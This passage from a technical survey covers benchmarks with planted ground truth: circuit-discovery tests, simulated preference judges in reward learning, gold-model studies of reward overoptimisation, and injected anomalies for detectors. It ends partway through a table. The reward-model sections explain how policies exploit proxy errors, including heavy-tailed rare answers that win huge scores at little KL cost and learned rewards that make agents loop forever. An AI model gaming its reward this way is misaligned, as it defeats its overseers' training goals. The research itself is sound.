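EAP ranked last in 2024 but well ahead of both versions of subnetwork probing in Tan and colleagues' comparison. Tan and colleagues tested a different set of models, and they used separate models to choose how to turn each method's scores into circuits, including whether to ignore the sign of a score. EAP's low rank in 2024 may have come partly from such choices. The order at the top also depended on the scoring. ACDC had the highest median when the AUROC used every threshold available for each method, but EAP-IG did when it used ten fixed circuit sizes.

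The high AUROC values make the methods look more accurate than they are. In the median case, only 5.7 per cent of a model's edges belong to the planted circuit, or about 15 edges in a graph of 262. A method that wrongly included 5 per cent of the other edges would add 12 false ones. A method can therefore have an AUROC above 0.95 and still miss about 40 per cent of the circuit when it is allowed to report no more edges than the circuit contains.

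InterpBench's 86 models also amount to fewer than 86 independent tests. Tan and colleagues dropped 48 of the models because they had the same circuits as 8 others. Many of the programs apply one formula, such as squaring or doubling, to every number in a list. The formula differs between programs, but a transformer can compute all of them with the same components. New models are also hard to add. When Tan and colleagues applied the training procedure to 30 more programs, 21 of the resulting models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

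### Whether the rankings carry over to natural models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested circuit-discovery methods on a model with a planted circuit and on natural models. They trained the first to contain a Mary-and-John circuit, in the style of InterpBench, and scored the methods on it by AUROC. Natural models have no known correct circuit, so there they measured how far a circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, with 0 being best. The table shows some of their results for the Mary-and-John task.

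| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
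| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact edge patching swaps each edge in turn and measures the effect that EAP only estimates. It was the best method on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the planted model. Mueller and colleagues caution that they had to use fewer examples for this method because it is slow. It also did poorly on Qwen.

If we leave it out, the nine other methods they tested rank in nearly the same order on the two natural models, GPT-2 and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The ranking on the planted model correlates at only 0.35 with GPT-2's and 0.58 with Qwen's. These figures are rough, since they come from one planted model and nine methods, several of them closely related, but they suggest that the planted ranking carries over only in part. EAP-IG averaged over activations did well everywhere. Information flow routes, which include an edge when one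 component's output resembles the next one's input, matched the other version of EAP-IG on the planted model but did worse than random scores on the same task in two larger natural models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

Some of the disagreement may come from the scores rather than the models. The distance measure disables edges using activations from other inputs, which favours methods that search for circuits in the same way. This probably explains much of the difference between the two versions of EAP on GPT-2. Preserving behaviour is also a different goal from recovering a circuit, even on planted models. In Tan and colleagues' tests, subnetwork probing on edges preserved behaviour slightly better than EAP-IG but recovered the planted edges less well. Applying the distance measure to Mueller and colleagues' planted model would show how much of the disagreement remains when the score is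 the same.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis and argue that a method that cannot find the circuits in such small models will not give faithful results on large ones. That would be right if the planted models were easier in every respect, but their very small gradients may make them harder for some methods. Plain EAP came last on InterpBench in 2024 but was among the most faithful methods on GPT-2 Small.

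## Simulated human preferences in reward learning

Benchmark makers can also plant a set of preferences. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function sets how much each step earns, but one that captures what people want is hard to write. In preference-based methods, a person compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Researchers fit a reward function to many such choices, then train the agent on it.

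Testing these methods on people is slow, and *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody has access to a person's true reward function. According to *PrefCLM* (2024), most researchers therefore use a simulated judge, a short program that compares clips using a planted reward function. The recovery score is usually how much planted reward the trained agent earns.

### One rule for producing the answers and fitting them

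The usual judge adds up the planted reward in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the Bradley–Terry rule, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives the probability of preferring the first clip:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

An option whose total is higher by 1 is chosen with probability 73 per cent, and one whose total is higher by 3 with probability 95 per cent. Some simulated judges sample their answers from these probabilities, as in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), and others always pick the option with the larger total.

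Most learning methods use the same formula in reverse, searching for the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. If the judge also follows the formula, the test matches the method's assumption and cannot show how the method performs when people choose in some other way.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed such an alternative. They argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. Let V be the most reward an agent can still collect from a given position. In a task without randomness, the regret of a clip is the reward lost through poor choices:

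regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

The regret rule replaces R₁ − R₂ in the formula with regret₂ − regret₁. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips both start ten steps from the goal.

| Clip | Summed reward | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −10 | −12 | 4 |

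The summed rewards are equal, so the usual rule gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The regret rule gives the first clip 1/(1 + e^−4), or about 98 per cent. In tasks with randomness, regret depends on the quality of the decision, not its result, so buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers from the regret rule determine which behaviour is optimal, but unlimited answers from the summed-reward rule may not. If we add 2 to every reward in the example, each step earns 1 and the best plan is never to reach the goal. But the totals of any two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so a summed-reward judge gives the same answers as before. A learner could therefore fit those answers perfectly and still train an agent to avoid the goal.

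### Tests on synthetic answers and on people

Knox and colleagues first tested each rule on answers generated with that same rule. They built 100 random grid worlds with deterministic moves, and made each clip from a random starting position and three random actions. For each rule, they generated one set of answers with noise and one without, then used the same rule to learn a reward function from them. The regret rule produced near-optimal agents more often at every dataset size. The difference in the agents' scores was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 86 per cent of the comparisons.

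This test gives each rule data that match its assumptions, so it can show only which rule would work better if people followed it. To study how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Each step cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. The participants then compared pairs of clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

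The researchers planted the reward function by teaching it to the participants but let them choose in their own way, so the design tests the choice rule separately from the reward. The researchers also made the best route hard to work out from most positions, which puts the regret rule at some disadvantage because it assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

The measure of fit was the average of −log P, where P is the probability that a rule gave to the participant's actual answer, so a lower value means a better fit.

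| Rule | Loss on human answers |
|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret rule fits better, but neither rule predicts individual answers well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because participants could answer "same", and every rule has a loss of at least 0.69 on those answers.

The regret rule's advantage in learning was smaller than one might expect from the synthetic tests. With about 20 to 90 human answers, it produced near-optimal agents more often than the summed-reward rule. With about 180 or more, both rules always produced near-optimal agents, though the regret rule's agents usually scored slightly higher. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the summed-reward rule. Without those comparisons, the summed-reward rule produced agents that did worse than random.

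### Mistaking regret for reward

If people choose by regret, most existing methods assume the wrong rule, yet many of them work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines why. A learner that assumes people choose by summed reward, but receives answers based on regret, learns each action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed, and treats it as a reward.

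In the goal example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. An agent trained on these numbers still heads for the goal. The same holds in general, because the best action in every position has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. The mistake even helped in simulations, where agents learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward because an advantage shows immediately whether an action was good.

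The learned rewards can all be too high or too low by the same amount, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the fit unchanged. If they are, say, 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away costs only 0.5. The agent can then gain 1 by stepping forwards and back, and it will do this forever instead of finishing. If the rewards are too low, every loop loses reward, so the agent will try to finish even in tasks where it should keep going.

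Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, all with regret-based answers. They compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, whether the most rewarding loop gained or lost reward correctly predicted which agent did better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task reduced the problem by moving the highest learned value in each position closer to 0.

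Whether a benchmark detects this mistake therefore depends on how it scores recovery. The learner fails a step-by-step comparison with the planted reward, because it has found a different function, but it may get a perfect score if the benchmark measures how much planted reward its agent earns. Knox and colleagues warn against taking their results as a reason to trust the summed-reward rule, because the learned values often still gave agents an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

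### Judges with human faults

B-Pref was an early attempt to make simulated judges less perfect. Lee and colleagues started with a judge that always picks the clip with more planted reward, then changed one thing about it at a time.

| Judge | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the larger total |
| Stoc | Samples its answer from the Bradley–Terry rule |
| Mistake | Picks the larger total, then reverses the answer 10 per cent of the time |
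| Skip | Declines to answer if both totals are too low |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10 per cent less weight than the step after it |

In tests on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, PrefPPO and the newer PEBBLE both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal judges, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, one of the harder tasks, the Skip and Equal judges were more useful than the Oracle. A perfect judge has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and those answers may teach the learner little.

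The faulty judges lowered the scores more than they changed the ranking. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most environments, and Lee and colleagues do not describe the ranking reversing from one judge to another. A researcher choosing between the two methods would probably have made the same choice using the Oracle alone, but would have expected much better performance than the methods achieve with a less reliable judge.

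The poor results with Stoc show that matching a method's assumptions does not always make a test easy. Both methods fit the exact rule Stoc follows, but a noisy judge gives less information per answer, and the number of answers was limited. Mistake, by contrast, breaks the rule. When one clip leads by 10, Mistake gives one wrong answer in ten, while Bradley–Terry predicts about one in 22,000.

All six judges still compare clips by summed reward. In the earlier example, both clips receive a reward of −1 at each step, so no weighting of the steps would make a judge favour the two steps towards the goal. B-Pref can therefore test whether a method copes with careless or short-sighted answers, but not whether it copes with people who judge by regret.

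### Which wrong models a learner can tolerate

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved which errors of this kind are harmless in a related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner infers a person's reward function by watching them act. The learner assumes a behavioural model f, which turns a reward function into behaviour, while the person actually follows a different model g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function R such that f(R) matches the behaviour that g produces from the true reward.

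Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call f robust to g if R is then guaranteed to be equivalent to the true reward. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two functions to agree on which behaviour is optimal, and the stricter requires them to rank all possible behaviours in the same order. They proved the following about the three commonest models:

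- A learner that assumes **perfectly optimal behaviour** tolerates no error in the model, even by the weaker standard.
- **Boltzmann rationality** assumes that people choose an action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how consistent they are. By the weaker standard, it tolerates any behaviour in which people sometimes take every action but take the best ones most often. By the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong β.
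- **Maximum causal entropy** assumes that people trade reward against keeping their choices random. By the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong weight on the randomness.

Suppose action A is best, B is second and C is worst, but a person picks them 60, 15 and 25 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann learner correctly ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B. This mistake does no harm if A is always available.

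None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two functions rank all behaviours identically. However small the error in the discount rate, they could not guarantee that the inferred reward function would be closer than 0.5 to the true one, a distance at which two functions are almost unrelated. The same is true of errors about how actions change the world.

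Many reward functions produce the same behaviour. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 cannot detect an added bonus of 0.99Φ(next position) − Φ(current position), where Φ is any function of position, because the bonus cancels out over time. If the true discount factor is 0.98, a remainder of 0.01Φ(next position) does not cancel. Φ can be any size, so the remainder can outweigh the original reward.

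This is a worst case, and a learner that favours small or simple reward functions might avoid it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results. Their theorems also do not apply directly to comparisons between clips, although the result about β has a simple counterpart there. Doubling β has the same effect on the Bradley–Terry rule as doubling every reward, which does not change which behaviour is best. A benchmark that varies only the judge's β therefore tests how many answers a method needs, not whether it still works when its model of people is wrong.

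### Closer to real people

Direct comparisons suggest that how well a simulated judge substitutes for a human one depends on the task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one method on seven datasets with both simulated and human judges. The average score was 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the gap came from two datasets for a walking robot. On one of these, the score fell from 108.1 with simulated answers to 90.8 with human ones.

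Simulated preferences can also understate how well a method works. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), two methods performed about as well with a simulated judge as with human answers, but a third did significantly worse with the simulated judge. The paper concludes that human and simulated answers are not interchangeable.

People may not weigh every moment of a clip equally. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) built a reward model that can give some moments more weight and take earlier events into account. When the model was trained on human answers, agents using it averaged 49 on four maze tasks, compared with 20 for the standard model and 59 for an agent trained on the true reward. On robot-arm tasks, it barely beat the standard model, 75 to 73. The new model also uses a different kind of network, so its different assumptions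 about people may not explain the whole gain.

Some newer judges are designed to break the standard assumptions. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users who disagree. Its judge represents each clip with three features of the kind that might capture a style of movement, and each user weights them differently. The features are nonlinear functions of the whole clip, while the method under test learns a reward for each step, so the method probably cannot represent the planted preferences exactly. The judge also adds B-Pref-style noise.

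Even this judge gives every user a fixed set of preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who rate language models' answers often have no settled preference and make one up on the spot. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of averaging out. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. If they are right, a realistic judge would sometimes have no planted preference to recover, and a sound method should then report finding none.

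In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried instead to make people match the method. In the delivery game, participants trained to calculate summed reward or regret followed the corresponding rule more closely than untrained participants. Training in the regret rule led to better reward functions, but training in the summed-reward rule led to comparatively poor ones. When participants moved to a new game, only the summed-reward training still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that learning the regret rule and then a second game was too tiring.

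Another option is to let the learner's model of people vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate whether a cognitive bias has affected each answer, and adjusts β accordingly. It reports more rational behaviour from the final model even after training on strongly biased answers. But language models have biases of their own, as do large learned reward models used as judges. In tests of biases such as wordiness and jargon, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that these models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 per cent of evaluations.

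## A large reward model standing in for human judgement

Developers use much the same method to train language models, with pairs of answers in place of clips. Training pushes the language model (the policy) towards answers that score highly on the learned reward function, or reward model, which is only a proxy for human judgement. If the longer answer was usually the better one in the comparisons, the proxy may reward length itself, and a policy trained on it for long enough will start to ramble. People would judge the policy's answers better at first and then worse, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

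Tracking the rise and fall takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting them by using a large reward model in place of people.

### How the setup works

1. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, built to predict human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" model.
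2. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
3. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The answer with the higher gold score always won.
4. Proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these labels. The other 10,000 served as a check.
5. The researchers optimised the policy against a proxy, and the gold model scored the resulting answers.

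The planted answer is the gold model's scoring, and the recovery score is the gold score that the optimised policy earns.

Gao and colleagues optimised the policy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They used the KL divergence to measure how far each method moved the policy. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a policy 5.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm) from the original, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives one 10 nats away.

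Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α, which sets the early gain, and its own β, which sets how fast overoptimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

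Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That is strong evidence that the formula describes this setup. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so there was less overoptimisation with them.

Simple noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then still brings half a point of gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, for which its score no longer predicts the gold score well.

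Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference with other models. They calculated the highest reward any method could reach at each KL. Best-of-n came close to this limit, and three common training methods stayed well below it.

### What the setup takes for granted

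The gold model is a neural network of the same type as the proxies, and the largest proxy is half its size. More labels or a bigger proxy can therefore bring the proxy closer to the gold model. Human labels have a further source of error, because a rater may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this error the main limitation of their work. Its absence should make remedies look better than they are, since a remedy only has to correct the proxy's errors about the labels.

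The labels also contain no noise and come from a single consistent judge, which can bias a test in either direction. Clean labels produce better proxies and leave less overoptimisation to remove, so a remedy's benefit may look too small. But a remedy that fails when labels are noisy will look safer than it is.

The gold model and the proxies all started from OpenAI's GPT-3 series of language models. Because their pretraining is related, they may overrate the same bad answers. When the policy produces such an answer, its gold score rises, which the benchmark records as an improvement. This should make overoptimisation look milder than it is and remedies look more effective than they are.

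Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of Google's language model T5 that differed only in their random seeds, and turned each copy into several reward models. When one reward model picked the best of n answers, others from the same copy scored its picks higher than reward models from different copies did. The effect is probably smaller in Gao and colleagues' setup, because the gold model was larger than every proxy and so could not share its pretrained weights with any of them.

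### Ensembles as a test case

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways of combining them: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The table applies these rules to invented scores from five reward models, with the penalty set to half the variance of the scores.

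| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fools one model | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fools all five | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean of the five models' scores ranks the answer that one model overrates above the sound one. The two cautious rules avoid that mistake, but no rule can correct an error that all five models share.

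Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The proxies came from a different family of models and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The five proxies in an ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels. They differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. To imitate disagreement between human raters, the researchers also made a version of the data with 25 per cent of the labels wrong.

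In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 and 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles beat a single proxy's final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The two cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores showed no overoptimisation with either kind of label. Taking the mean showed none with clean labels but overoptimised with noisy ones. The clean-label tests therefore understated how much ensembles help and made averaging look safer than it was.

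In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty removed the rest. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large and lost much of its gold score as a result.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human preferences and compared ensembles built from one pretrained copy of T5 with ensembles built from five separately pretrained copies. In one test, the reward models chose the best of 64 summaries of each online post, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble from one copy, and 90 per cent with an ensemble from five copies.

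Even the five-copy ensembles shared errors:

- After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists. In the human data, only about 8 per cent did, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Training for good summaries doubled their length and increased copying from the original post.
- Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them.

All the reward models in the ensemble favoured these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

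Coste and colleagues used one-copy ensembles, the kind that helped least in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. This is consistent with the suspicion that the gold setup flatters ensembles, but it does not show by how much. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and Coste and colleagues pushed best-of-n much further. Eisenstein and colleagues also relied on models to judge the results. Their usual judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, and a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons detected more overoptimisation.

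The label noise in Coste and colleagues' experiments is also milder than human error in one respect, because random mistakes favour no particular kind of answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies were biased in particular directions, and every member of an ensemble would learn that kind of bias.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved what happens as an ensemble grows. Write each proxy's score as

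score = truth + b + e

where b is an error that all the proxies share and e is an independent error. Averaging n proxies divides the typical size of the independent part by √n, so five proxies cut it by 55 per cent. The shared part stays the same, however many proxies there are. The policy's expected true reward therefore approaches that of a policy trained on truth + b.

### Errors with heavy tails

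The KL penalty is a common remedy, meant to keep the policy close to the kind of answers on which the proxy is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL and worked much like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct).

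A policy can exploit such errors by leaving almost all its answers unchanged and very occasionally giving one with an enormous proxy score. Let q be the probability that the original policy scores above t. Raising this probability to p produces a KL divergence of about p log(p/q) from the original policy. Raising the average score by at least 10 points requires p to be about 10/t. The table compares the resulting KL divergence for a heavy tail and an exponential one.

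| Score t | Probability p | KL cost if q = t⁻³ | KL cost if q = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 9.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can reach any average proxy score with almost no KL divergence, and it needs less as the scores become more extreme. If those extreme scores are errors, the policy's answers are no better than before. Training may not find such a policy, since many others also score highly.

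Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty makes the policy's true quality grow without limit if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They doubt that errors are independent in practice.

The researchers' tests of two open reward models suggested that the scores had light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models scored unusually highly. Using the best example they found for 1 per cent of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

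If gold and proxy scores are both light-tailed, the difference between them is too. A gold setup built from such models therefore cannot produce the failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause under a KL penalty. A penalty that passed a test there could still fail with another source of reward that has such errors.

### Gold-model experiments since 2025

Another remedy is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the current policy generated new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters on the labels and used that proxy to train the policy.

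The most reliable version pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive, although some overoptimisation remained and the gains had shrunk after the third round. An ensemble of the proxies from successive rounds added little at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million it did almost as well as pooling the labels.

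The gold setup probably makes this remedy look more effective than it would be with human raters. The gold model scores answers by the same standard in every round, so each new proxy can move closer to that standard. Human raters may find it harder to judge answers that training has optimised to win their approval, which would introduce new errors into the labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relaxed two of the original assumptions. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and came from a different family than the proxies, which had 0.6 to 4 billion. In some runs they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry rule, which changed 33.6 per cent of them.

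They also studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons M, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the gold rewards, K is the KL and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, more KL cannot help without more comparisons. More comparisons help slowly, since raising their number from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40 per cent.

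The experimental results fitted this pattern well, with and without label noise. For the smallest proxy, they were consistent with both √log M and log M, which fitted far better than M or √M. The slow growth therefore does not depend on clean labels or on related pretraining. It may still depend on the judge being a neural network, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

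Researchers still use the setup for new kinds of reward model. For example, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports gold ratings for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with reward models of five sizes.

### Comparisons with human raters

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories to measure how much the average rating rose when texts with high proxy scores got more weight. The gain was close to A√KL + B·KL, the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve.

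This is weak support for the gold-model curve, because Choi and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any proxy produces a curve of that form when the KL is small enough. Their main tests stop at a KL of 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers usually produces a KL of about 0.19. They also warn that a negative B does not predict an eventual fall.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *AlpacaFarm*, the project that also supplied Coste and colleagues' gold model. They trained policies on human labels and on labels from language models that imitated human raters. Overoptimisation appeared with the human labels and with a pool of 13 simulated raters whose answers the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the time, but not with a single GPT-4 judge.

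The single judge had agreed with people 65 per cent of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66 per cent). High agreement is therefore not enough to show that a simulated judge can replace people in a test of overoptimisation. The result also supports Coste and colleagues' decision to add label noise.

Gao and colleagues, however, saw overoptimisation with perfectly clean labels, so noise is not always necessary. They used smaller proxies than the 7-billion-parameter reward models in AlpacaFarm and much larger values of n in best-of-n sampling, which may explain the difference.

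Dubois and colleagues also compared eleven methods in the noisy simulation and with people. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when only the models the researchers trained themselves were included. This is good evidence that a noisy simulated judge can rank ordinary training methods. None of their reference methods used an ensemble, so the comparison does not show whether people would see the improvements that Coste and colleagues measured with a gold model.

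## Injected anomalies in tables and time series

An anomaly detector scores each record in a mostly ordinary set for how unusual it is. Banks use such detectors to flag fraud, factories use them to spot failing machines, and researchers have begun to apply them to the activations of language models. A detector usually has no examples of what it should find, so its designers must make assumptions about what counts as unusual. Anyone who plants anomalies for a benchmark must also decide what counts as unusual.

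Two established detectors rest on different assumptions. K-nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) scores a record by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the user chooses k. Local outlier factor (LOF) compares the crowding around a record with the crowding around its neighbours. Roughly, it divides the record's distance to its neighbours by those neighbours' distance to their own neighbours, so an ordinary record scores about 1. The table gives invented distances for data with one dense and one sparse group of ordinary records.

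| Record | Distance to its neighbours (KNN score) | Their distance to their neighbours | Ratio (rough LOF score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in the dense group | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, in the sparse group | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Anomaly just outside the dense group | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Anomaly far away, among other scattered anomalies | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Anomaly in a tight clump of anomalies | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

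KNN ranks the anomaly beside the dense group as less anomalous than ordinary records in the sparse group. LOF easily finds that anomaly but misses the distant one, because its neighbours are just as isolated. Both methods miss the anomalies that are clumped together.

### How ADBench makes its anomalies

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of 30 detectors for tables of data. For its planted tests, the researchers took 47 existing datasets and discarded the original anomalies, because nobody knew what kind they were. They then fitted a statistical model to the ordinary records. New ordinary records come from this model, and there are four recipes for anomalies:

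- **Local anomalies** come from a model that describes the data as a mixture of bell-shaped groups. The generator multiplies each group's covariance by 5, so the anomalies have the same centres as the ordinary records but spread about 2.2 times as far.
- **Global anomalies** take each feature's value uniformly from a slightly widened range, between 1.1 times its minimum and 1.1 times its maximum.
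- **Dependency anomalies** keep each feature's own distribution but lose the relations between features. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg are both possible, but they rarely occur together.
- **Clustered anomalies** form groups of their own, because the generator multiplies the mean of the ordinary records by 5.

The recipes do not always produce the kind of anomaly they are named for. The distance a clustered anomaly moves depends on where the feature's scale has its zero. If the mean temperature is 20 degrees Celsius, the anomalies move 80 degrees. If the same data are in kelvin, they move about 1,170 kelvin. If a feature's mean is zero, the anomalies do not move along that feature.

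Local anomalies can also fall among ordinary records. For a single group with two features, 45 per cent of the local anomalies fall inside the ellipse that contains 95 per cent of the ordinary records. With ten features, only about 4 per cent fall inside the equivalent region. Even a perfect detector would therefore score below the maximum, by a larger margin on some datasets than on others.

Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, developed the approach that ADBench extends. They also scored ideal detectors, given the exact distributions of ordinary records and anomalies, to show how much of a real detector's shortfall was unavoidable.

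### A different winner for each kind

Han and colleagues found that LOF significantly outperformed every other unsupervised detector on local anomalies, and that KNN did so on global ones. LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies. In *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026) reran the generators on 46 datasets. The table shows some of their average AUROC scores. Isolation forest measures how quickly random splits of the data separate a record from the rest, and principal component analysis (PCA) flags records that do not fit the main directions of variation.

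| Detector | Local | Global | Dependency | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
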